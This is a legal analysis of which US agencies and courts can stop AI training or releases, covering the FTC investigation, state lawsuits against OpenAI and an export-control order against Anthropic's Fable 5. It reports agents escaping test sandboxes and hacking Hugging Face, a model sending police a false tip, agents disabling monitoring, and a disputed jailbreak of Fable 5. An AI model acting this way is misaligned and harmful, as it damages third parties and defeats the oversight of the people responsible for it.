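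Even with a therapy chatbot, the FDA could not normally stop the training run, because its control over device research, like its control over drug research through the IND, starts with tests on people. An exception would arise if a developer trained its model on live conversations with depressed patients, since that training would be part of a clinical study. Halting the study would stop that part of the training, but the developer could continue with simulated patients.

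### Training with live tools

The FDA claimed authority over the transfer of a cloned embryo into a womb, but not over the laboratory work before it. Pre-training resembles that laboratory work because the model has no contact with anyone outside the developer. Releasing the model, or testing it with volunteers, resembles use in people.

Training with live tools is hard to classify. The developer is still adjusting the weights and has no patients or customers, so under both statutes this looks like laboratory work. But unlike an embryo in a dish, a model with an internet connection can harm strangers, as the 2026 break-ins showed. Clinical-trial rules do not help much, because they mainly protect trial participants, and someone whose computer a model attacks is not a participant.

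An imminent-hazard suit by the CPSC would better address a danger that arises before a product is sold. If a company were testing an unsold robot lawnmower that kept breaking through the fence and heading for a playground, a judge could order the company to stop the tests, because the mower is an article produced for consumers and the danger to the children does not depend on a sale. If a model were an article, the CPSC could ask for the same order when a model in training kept breaking out of its test environment. The agency would also need to show an imminent risk of death, serious illness or severe injury. An attack on hospital equipment might meet that standard, but the theft of a customer database would not.

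## The FTC investigation and the state lawsuits of 2026

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers and competition across most of the American economy. The FTC Act, its main statute, bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce." Because the ban covers conduct, the FTC does not have to show that a model is an article or a device, or that anyone has sold it. In 2026 the agency investigated OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI organisations under this law, and several states sued OpenAI under similar state laws.

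### Break-ins before release

On 21 July OpenAI announced that an AI system it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from outside networks. The system had then broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. It used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California alleges that hundreds of agents took part and that the attack lasted about two and a half days, as TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports.

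Other incidents came to light over the following months. OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian portal for Medicare statistics, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*. One of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, Infobae reports, and Anthropic's agents tried to fill in visa forms on the State Department's website. In September OpenAI reported that an agent had reached a public chatbot through a gap in its training sandbox, and that the company had paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

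These incidents happened during training, evaluation and internal deployment, when most product-safety powers have not yet begun.

OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack as evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed." Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told Reuters in September that reviews of the logs showed systems following instructions, not acting on their own. The difference may matter less in court. If a company knows that its agents tend to break out and tests them in an insecure sandbox anyway, a judge can hold it responsible for the damage without deciding whether the agents had "gone rogue."

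### The FTC's investigation

The FTC confirmed its investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic on 30 September, the day after the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agency had opened the investigation during the summer. According to a senior official, Ferguson acted before the Hugging Face incident. The investigation also covers METR, a nonprofit research group that both companies had used to analyse their agents' behaviour. According to Infobae, Reuters called the investigation the first official American enforcement action over runaway AI agents.

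On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas. Each was more than 50 pages long. The agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies received similar demands, but the FTC would not say whether OpenAI's executives were among them. Anthropic filed to go public the same day and warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. By early November the FTC had announced no formal action against either company.

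When the investigation became public, an FTC official said, "We're not telling them to stop." In October, Jay Clayton, who heads President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, said the FTC could prevent a model's release. The two statements are compatible, because the FTC may have a power it has chosen not to use. But Clayton is right only if releasing a model can violate the FTC Act and a court can stop the release in time.

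The FTC could argue that a developer had deceived the public, for example by advertising its tests as secure when it knew they were not. The demands for marketing materials suggest that the FTC is considering this. The current Commission also prefers deception cases. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) finds that the Commission has cut back enforcement aimed at what AI products can do but still pursues companies that lie about them. A policy statement on AI accuracy that the Commission proposed in July also relies on the law against deception. However, a company can normally cure a deception by dropping the claim or making it true. To keep a model off the market, the FTC would probably have to show that releasing it was unfair.

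### The unfairness test

Congress put the modern test for unfairness into the FTC Act in 1994. To be unfair, a practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers. Consumers must have no reasonable way to avoid the injury, and the practice's benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it.

Hugging Face may not count as a "consumer," because it is a business and was not a customer for the model that attacked it. Courts have accepted that small businesses can be consumers under the Act, and the FTC recently brought a case against Air AI for misleading small businesses, among others, but those businesses were customers.

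*FTC v. Neovi* (2010) helps the agency more. Neovi ran a website that let people create cheques drawn on any bank account without proving that the account was theirs. Fraudsters used it to take money from strangers. The federal appeals court for the western states held that Neovi's practice was unfair, even though the account holders had never dealt with the company and others had committed the fraud. By that reasoning, a developer could be liable for injuring people who have never used its model. The FTC could also rely on injuries to Hugging Face's own users, but it would need evidence that they had lost money, time or private data.

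A harm that has not yet happened counts only if the practice is "likely to cause" it. The main dispute over those words involved LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory. An employee had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file with the personal details of about 9,300 patients. The Commission reasoned that a practice could be unfair if the possible injury was very large, even if its probability was low. In 2016 the appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama put the Commission's order on hold while LabMD appealed. The judges doubted that the word "likely" could cover an injury with a low probability.

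Their reading would help the FTC act against some dangers but not others. If a developer keeps running the same tests in the same sandbox, another break-in is likely in the everyday sense. California counts more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing. But suppose experts put the chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe at one in twenty. Most people would consider that risk intolerable, but the catastrophe would not be likely in the everyday sense, so the FTC has the least power to act early against the harms people fear most.

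The second element is easier to prove. Hugging Face could not have fixed a flaw it did not know about, and it had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. A stranger whose computer is attacked by a released model could not have avoided the injury either, but a user who takes medical advice from a chatbot after reading a clear warning perhaps could have.

The third element depends on how the FTC defines the practice. If the practice is developing frontier models, the benefits are enormous, because hundreds of millions of people use the results. If it is using a sandbox with known weaknesses to test a model that can hack, the only benefits are the time and money the developer saves by not building a better sandbox. The FTC would have a much better chance with the second definition. But an order has to address the practice that the FTC proved unfair, so the developer would only have to fix its sandbox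 and could then continue training.

### What the FTC could order

The FTC has to bring a case before it can order a company to stop. It can issue an administrative complaint, which an administrative law judge hears before the commissioners decide. If they find a violation, they can issue a cease-and-desist order, which the company can appeal to a federal appeals court. This can take years. The FTC issued its complaint against LabMD in 2013 and lost the appeal in 2018. Most companies avoid the process by agreeing to a consent order. A company that breaks a final order can face civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

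To block a release, the FTC would need to ask a federal district court for an injunction, which the Act allows against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. The FTC could sue as soon as the developer announced a release date, but it would have to persuade a judge that the release itself would probably be unlawful.

There is a precedent for taking software off the market in this way. In 2008 the FTC sued CyberSpy, which sold RemoteSpy, a program that customers could secretly install on other people's computers to record everything typed there. A federal court in Florida temporarily halted sales. The victims were not the seller's customers, as in an AI attack on a stranger. But CyberSpy sold the program for secret spying, advertising it as undetectable and explaining how to disguise it. A frontier model has many lawful uses, and its developer does not advertise it for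 break-ins.

The current Commission has rejected a broader theory. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing service, of giving users the means to produce fake customer reviews, and Rytr agreed to an order that barred it from offering any service for generating reviews. In December 2025 the FTC reopened the case and set the order aside. As DiResta recounts, it found that the complaint did not allege that Rytr had written deceptive material itself, that the product was inherently deceptive, or that Rytr had reason to know users would break the law. The FTC adopted an earlier dissent by Ferguson, who objected to treating an AI tool as illegal "merely because of the possibility that someone might use it for fraud."

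After Rytr, the FTC would struggle to block a model on the ground that criminals might misuse it. It could still act against a developer whose agent broke into computers during the developer's own tests. That would not contradict its decision in Rytr, because no customer misused the model and the developer had good reason to expect more incidents after the first few.

The FTC also used the unfairness test against a dangerous product, a tractor, in *International Harvester* (1984). If a farmer loosened the fuel cap while the engine was hot, petrol could shoot out and catch fire. These accidents had caused serious burns and at least one death. The Commission held that the company had acted unfairly by not giving farmers an adequate warning, even though few of its tractors had injured anyone. The injuries were severe, farmers could not avoid a danger they did not know about, and a warning would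 have cost little compared with the harm.

The case shows that an unfair practice can involve physical danger, and that a rare accident can count if it is serious enough. It provides less support for an order against a release, because the unfair practice was the failure to warn, and the decision did not restrict making or selling tractors. The Commission also issued no order, because the company had already sent warnings and stopped making petrol tractors. A developer that had paused its training and repaired its sandbox would ask for the same treatment.

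Any order would also have to be specific. The FTC had ordered LabMD to set up a "comprehensive" and "reasonably designed" security programme. In 2018 the appeals court assumed that LabMD's practices had been unfair but threw out the order, because it did not require LabMD to stop any particular practice and a judge asked to enforce it would have had to work out what counted as reasonable. An order to make frontier models "reasonably safe" would have the same defect, and experts disagree far more about AI safety than about securing a laboratory's computers. Since *LabMD*, the FTC has written more detailed security orders.

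Some FTC consent orders have already required companies to delete AI models. In 2021 the photo-storage company Everalbum agreed to delete facial-recognition models it had built from users' photos, after the FTC alleged that it had misled users about how it would use them. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete models built with data it had allegedly collected from children without their parents' consent. These orders are among the strongest remedies that any American agency has obtained against a model, but they were based on how the companies got the data, not on what the models could do.

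The FTC's 2023 order against Rite Aid comes closer to a safety measure. The pharmacy chain had used facial recognition to identify suspected shoplifters, and false matches led staff to follow, search or accuse innocent customers. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had unfairly failed to take reasonable precautions. Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for surveillance for five years and to delete the images and the models built from them. The FTC could cite this as an unfairness case that stopped a company from using an AI system. However, the system had already harmed customers, and Rite Aid accepted the ban in a settlement.

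Frontier developers might refuse to settle, and the Supreme Court reads the FTC's remedies narrowly. In 2021 it held unanimously that the FTC's power to obtain an injunction did not let it make a company repay its customers, although lower courts had ordered such repayments for decades. The FTC itself accepts that it cannot ban some practices. Arnold & Porter's *The FTC Ramps Up Its Pricing-Related Inquiries* (2026) reports that in August the agency acknowledged that Congress had not authorised it to prohibit personalised pricing altogether, and claimed only the power to pursue particular pricing practices that are unfair or deceptive.

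Clayton's claim is therefore right only in a narrow sense. If a developer was about to release an agent that kept breaking into outside systems, the FTC could ask a judge to delay the release until the developer had fixed the problem, and it might well win. But the FTC could not require every developer to get its approval before releasing a frontier model. The FTC Act does not mention premarket approval, and the major questions doctrine would count heavily against such a requirement.

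The FTC may have a stronger case against some kinds of training than against a release. To block a release, it has to predict what the model will do, whereas in the testing incidents a practice inside the company has already caused injury. A court could forbid OpenAI to train or test agents with live tools in any sandbox that did not meet specified conditions. The case would not extend to pre-training, because no break-in has occurred while a model was only predicting text.

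### The President's control of the FTC

The FTC is supposed to be independent, and no more than three of its five commissioners may belong to the same party. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court held that the President could not dismiss an FTC commissioner over policy differences. President Trump still dismissed both Democratic commissioners in March 2025. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, challenged her dismissal and won in the lower courts, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court allowed the President to keep her out of office while it considered her case. The Court had issued a similar interim order about the dismissed CPSC commissioners two months earlier. In December 2025 it heard argument on whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*.

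The interim order was enough to change how the agency worked. A year later the Commission had two members, both Republicans, and the President had nominated a third, according to Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House also directed the FTC to review its earlier investigations and orders for any that "unduly burden AI innovation," and the FTC relied on that plan when it set aside the Rytr order.

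Ferguson also co-chairs a White House task force that has ordered AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Even if the FTC Act lets the Commission ask a court to halt a major training run, the current Commission is unlikely to do so unless the President wants it to. State attorneys general do not answer to the President and have been more willing to sue.

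### Florida's request to stop development

The Florida Attorney General's Office filed the first of the state lawsuits on 1 June. Its *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of marketing ChatGPT as safe while knowing that it was not. It alleges that the chatbot helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, made minors addicted and collected young children's data without their parents' consent. The ten counts include negligence, defective design, fraud and public nuisance. The state also relies on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, using a three-part test of unfairness nearly the same as the FTC's. Wilful violations of the Act can carry penalties of up to $10,000 each.

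On 28 September, Florida asked a state judge for a temporary injunction barring OpenAI from developing any AI models without independent third-party guardrails and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). The state's June complaint had not asked the court to restrict development. The injunction would also stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, calling it safe or accurate, giving it false human attributes, or letting it prolong conversations to keep users engaged.

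Most of the motion is ordinary consumer protection, but its first request would apply to training. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* describes that request as one to stop model development, which means training. An injunction binds a person or company, so a judge can issue one before a product goes on sale. The requested injunction would cover pre-training and models that OpenAI never intended to release. It is not limited to frontier models, so as written, OpenAI would need outside approval even to train a spam filter.

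Florida relied heavily on statements by OpenAI's own leaders. Altman had told the UN Security Council that the company should not train models unless it could make "an extremely strong case" that they would stay under human control. Paul Christiano, a new member of its board, had said there was "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. OpenAI's leaders had also asked governments to act, and Florida presented its motion as an answer to their "cry for help." OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and wanted rules for the whole industry.

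Statements like these are good evidence that the danger is real, since they come from people with no obvious reason to exaggerate it in public. But they do not give the court any additional power, because a company that asks Congress for a law has not agreed to let one state judge decide which models it may train. The judge had not yet ruled when FOX 13 reported on the motion in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*.

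### What stands in Florida's way

The motion fits poorly with the lawsuit. Nearly all the injuries in the June complaint come from conversations with a released chatbot. A temporary injunction is supposed to protect the court's ability to grant the final remedies the plaintiff seeks, and none of the remedies Florida lists concerns new models. In a 1945 case about diamond companies, the U.S. Supreme Court set aside a preliminary injunction because it dealt with matters outside the lawsuit. That ruling binds only federal courts, but a Florida judge could easily find it persuasive. Florida could amend its complaint to include the break-ins, but it would then need to show how they had injured people in Florida.

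A Florida court may also have little power over training in other states. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and a company can train a model in any state with a suitable data centre. The motion relies on a section of the Florida statute that makes an injunction "effective throughout the state," and Tom's Hardware doubts that the injunction would have force beyond Florida. The judge could order OpenAI not to offer a model to Floridians until an outside body had approved it, but an order about a data centre in Texas would be much harder to defend. The Constitution also limits a state's power to control business elsewhere, although the Supreme Court read that limit narrowly in 2023, when it upheld California's rules on pork from pigs raised in other states. OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back.

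The wording would also be a problem, because Florida's court rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids. "Independent third-party guardrails and approval" leaves open who the third party is, what standard it applies, and what happens if it never answers. The FTC's order in *LabMD* failed for much the same reason. American courts often appoint outside monitors, and FTC orders commonly require independent security assessments. But giving an outside reviewer a veto over new products is unusual, and a court would want a statute or an agreement as a basis for it.

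OpenAI's pause also makes an emergency order look less urgent. The pause does not end the dispute, because courts know that a defendant can stop a practice when sued and resume it once the case is over. But a temporary injunction is for harm that cannot wait until trial, so Florida would have to explain why it needs one against training that has already stopped. Florida's best answer is that OpenAI alone decides when the pause ends. Any state order of this kind could also face a federal preemption challenge.

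### ChatGPT as a defective product

Florida has firmer ground for its claim that ChatGPT is a defective product. On 14 October at least eight states, by the Associated Press's count, brought similar claims about ChatGPT's effects on its users. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that they sued in courts across the country, so these are separate but coordinated cases. Some of the states are Republican-led and others are Democratic-led. They allege that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged paranoia. OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve it.

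In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida considered whether a chatbot app could be a product. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after months of intimate conversations with characters on the chatbot app Character.AI. She sued the app's maker under product-liability law. The company argued that the app was a service and that its conversations were speech protected by the First Amendment.

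The judge refused to dismiss most of the case. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of any real check on users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. Another court had drawn a similar distinction between self-hypnosis tapes and the ideas recorded on them. She was also not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. She let claims continue against Google, which had allegedly supplied part of the technology behind the app, so a model developer could be liable for a product that another company sells.

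*Garcia* is useful to the states, but it was an early ruling by one trial judge, and no appeals court reviewed it because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The judge applied the common law of injuries, which courts develop case by case and have often extended to new kinds of goods. Her ruling is therefore not authority on what "article" means in the CPSC's statute.

Product-liability law also does not extend easily to training. Courts judge a product as it was when it left the maker's control. Florida's complaint accordingly alleges that ChatGPT is defective when it "leaves Defendants' control" and reaches users. A model still in training has not left its maker's control in the sense relevant to product law. If the states win, OpenAI may have to retrain ChatGPT to remove a harmful feature, such as a habit of agreeing with delusions. That would influence how the company trains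 its models, but OpenAI would still decide what to train and when.

### California's nuisance case

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, in the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. It filed in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, which avoids most of the geographic problem in Florida's case. The suit also directly concerns conduct before release. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). He wants the court to make OpenAI test and develop its models safely, give up profits from the risky practices and pay penalties.

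The state makes three main claims. The first is that OpenAI misled consumers about how safely it tested its models. The second is that the company broke California's law against unfair business practices, which lets a court restrain a business that merely "proposes to engage" in such a practice. The third is that OpenAI's development practices are a public nuisance, meaning conduct that interferes with the health, safety or property of the community at large.

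Nuisance law fits training better than product law does. Courts have long used it against dangerous activities, such as storing explosives near houses, and it doesn't require a sale or that the victims be consumers. In recent decades states have extended nuisance law to products, with mixed results. A California appeals court held in 2017 that paint companies had created a nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply nuisance law to the marketing of opioids and overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson. California's case against OpenAI is closer to the explosives cases, because it concerns something that escaped from the company's premises and damaged other people's property.

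OpenAI will probably argue that it did not foresee the attack. It has called the Hugging Face break-in "unprecedented," and its spokesman said the state was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The spokesman's point is a weak defence, since a risk that the whole industry recognises is foreseeable. Bonta says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company knew its models were dangerous and still tested them without proper oversight, in an environment with exploitable flaws. Foreseeability is harder to prove for the first break-in than for the later ones. Reuters has reported that OpenAI's agents probed Hugging Face as early as May, which would help the state if true.

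California also alleges that OpenAI withheld "the full universe of incidents" and answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and published detailed technical and independent reports. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. Attacks during training produce no customer complaints, so a lawsuit may be one of the few ways a state can find out about them.

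California would still have to specify what OpenAI must do. An order to develop models "safely" would be as vague as the one in *LabMD*. A judge could more easily require specific measures. For example, the order could require OpenAI to have outside experts try to break each sandbox before agents with hacking abilities run in it, to give the sandbox no route to the internet, and to ensure that a person can halt a run at any time. Such an order would control how OpenAI trains its agents without requiring it to seek permission for each new model.

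## The 2026 export-control order against Claude Fable 5

The Commerce Department took Claude Fable 5, a released frontier model, off the market in a single evening using export controls, the rules about what American companies may send abroad. It did not go to a judge or use a product-safety statute. Five months later, California filed a lawsuit that asks a judge to change how OpenAI trains and tests its agents.

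### The shutdown

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and was available only to a limited group. Officials had told Anthropic that the release would be the first test of an executive order on frontier AI that President Trump had signed a week earlier, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

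At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The company now needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied worldwide and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. News Times (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. Within hours, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

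On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence, and Anthropic's foreign employees could work with it again. Fable 5 remained unavailable until about 30 June. S&P Global (2026) calls the outcome of the negotiations a partial reversal, while FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reports that the government lifted the restrictions. Fable 5 returned with tighter safeguards and, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, passed requests to weaker models more often than before.

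### How a rule about foreigners stopped all use

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally publishes a list of the items that need a licence. But BIS can also tell one company in a private letter, known as an "is informed" letter, that a particular export needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once, and nobody outside the government can comment first. In August 2022, BIS used one to restrict Nvidia's sales of certain chips to China and Russia.

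Lutnick cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

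The worldwide shutdown followed from the rule on "deemed exports". Under this rule, an engineer in California who gives controlled technology to an Indian colleague in the same office is treated as exporting it to India. To obey the letter while keeping its American customers, Anthropic would have had to know whether each user was a citizen or permanent resident. An internet address can suggest where a user is, but it doesn't show their immigration status. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, many of whom may never have visited its website, because other companies had built the model into coding tools and sales software, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out.

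### The dispute over the danger

Lutnick gave no reasons in the letter. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, later presented the government's side, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. In his account, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Sacks said the jailbreak made Fable 5 usable as a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to get Mythos 5's full hacking abilities out of Fable 5.

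Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives a very different account. According to the company, it had seen only a narrow technique, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. This turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Before the launch, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped Anthropic attack the safeguards for thousands of hours. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic thought that every developer's safeguards had narrow weaknesses, so recalling models over them would stop nearly all releases. A source close to the company also denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything.

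Outsiders cannot easily tell who was right, because the two sides describe different discoveries and the government shared its evidence with Anthropic only verbally. If GPT-5.5 could do the same things, the order kept very little from foreign spies. But if anyone who knew the trick could use Fable 5's full hacking abilities, a demonstration on minor flaws would understate the danger. The tighter safeguards may have fixed a real problem, but with its best product switched off, Anthropic might also have accepted changes it thought unnecessary.

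Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, does this kind of evaluation.

### Is using a model an export?

The government's case is strongest for the model's weights. If Anthropic gives a foreign researcher a copy of them, it has handed over the technology itself. Customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so in their case Commerce has to show that the company "releases" its technology whenever the model answers a question.

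Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is not. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question sees the answer, but not the weights, the source code or the model's design. BIS also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving a copy, is not an export. Mayer Brown notes that these opinions were still on the agency's website when Lutnick sent his letter. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use. The bill suggests that BIS does not already have this power, but it is weaker evidence than the opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has.

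Commerce could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by using it. In a process called distillation, the rival asks the model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. The Harvard essay answers with an analogy to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes work back from object code to the source code that a programmer wrote, but under the regulations, giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is still not a deemed export. This answer works well for users inside the country but less well for users abroad, because sending object code overseas can still be an export.

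Rozenshtein also considers whether the model's answers could be the export. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer containing a working cyberattack might qualify. But ordinary answers, such as recipes, would not, and Lutnick restricted the whole model. To justify that, Commerce would have to show that it could stop the dangerous answers only by blocking every answer, which depends on how good Anthropic's safeguards were.

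The order was also much wider than the rule behind it. Section 744.22 covers military intelligence in particular countries, but the order applied worldwide, including to people with no connection to military intelligence. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but knows of no precedent for using that concern to justify a worldwide licence requirement. *Just Security*'s "Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic 'Export Controls Directive'" likewise treats "is informed" letters as fairly routine and the breadth of this one as unprecedented.

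Commerce may also have skipped a required step. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether it had followed the interagency and public-notice process in section 4817(b)(2) before treating the models as an emerging technology (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). Kessler later said that "is informed" letters do not need the same interagency review as licence applications. This general statement about letters does not explain why Commerce could use section 4817 without following its process.

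Some export lawyers were more sympathetic to the government. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless finds its case persuasive because export law has always covered intangible technology and a leak may be impossible to undo. On this view, officials should stop the export first and argue about the technical details later. This is a sensible rule for real exports, but applying it here assumes that using a hosted model is an export, which is the point in dispute.

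A court would probably have upheld the order as it applied to model weights but not as it applied to ordinary customers. Commerce was contradicting its own published advice, which would have counted against it under *Loper Bright*. But judges are often reluctant to overrule national security decisions, and the major questions doctrine may be weaker in foreign affairs, as Justice Kavanaugh argued in the tariff case. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts most decisions under it from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a challenger has to make the harder argument that officials exceeded their legal powers.

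Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, did make that argument when it sued on 23 June. Anthropic had far more money at stake, but it obeyed the letter and negotiated. It got Fable 5 back in less than three weeks, faster than most lawsuits are resolved, and Legion then had much less to gain from a ruling. A developer with a blocked model has a strong reason to sue but may have an even stronger one to make a deal.

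### What export controls can reach

Export law avoids some problems a product-safety agency would face. It covers software and technology, so Commerce does not have to argue that a model is an "article". It also applies to transfers even without a sale, so Commerce could send a letter about a model that is still inside the company.

Export controls address a much narrower range of harms. Commerce uses them to keep dangerous technology from foreign adversaries. No export would take place if an American used the jailbreak to attack an American hospital, or if a model escaped its developer's control and damaged computers in the next town.

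Commerce can refuse a licence or attach conditions to one, but it has no general power to order a developer to repair a model's safeguards or to retrain or delete the model. The changes to Fable 5 came out of negotiations with its developer, which wanted the model to be available again.

| Activity | Could export controls cover it? |
|---|---|
| Training in the United States by citizens and permanent residents | No, because nobody transfers anything to a foreigner |
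| Training or internal deployment with foreign staff | Yes, if the staff handle the weights |
| Sending weights to a data centre abroad | Yes |
| Hosted access for foreigners | Only if using a model is an export |
| Hosted access for Americans | Not directly, but the developer must be able to tell who they are |
| Publishing weights for anyone to copy | Doubtful, because published software generally falls outside the regulations |

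Commerce therefore has little power over domestic training. It could slow training by denying foreign researchers, on whom American laboratories depend heavily, access to the weights. But this would be a clumsy way to make a model safer. Rozenshtein warns that it might exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government. A developer with enough American staff could also continue the same training run.

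### Executive Order 14409

Fable 5 was supposed to be a test case for Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In it, the President told several departments to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models are "covered frontier models." The departments also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing those models.

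Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some people in the industry had wanted 14 days.

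Section 3(c) of the executive order says that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause has limited effect. A President cannot create a licensing power by executive order anyway, because such a power must come from the Constitution or a statute. The clause also applies only to section 3, and section 5 leaves every agency's existing powers intact. Commerce could therefore send its letter to Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order.

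A White House official said the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, representatives of more than ten companies went to the White House to review it. Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reports that the framework covers only closed models, so for now it does not apply to a developer that publishes its weights. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and would show it only to companies that might take part.

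Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the document under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. The group also wanted to know which companies were involved and what legal authority the government was using (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). A White House spokesperson told reporters that the government would not "broadcast" information to everyone just because it was unclassified (TechRadar, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

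On 30 October the government told the group that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. The government's list, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), includes the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, and 28 messages telling AI laboratories which partners could use a model before its release. The government identified only one record for the legal authority, a draft executive order from May. It said that disclosure could gravely damage national security and that some of the records contained confidential business information. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

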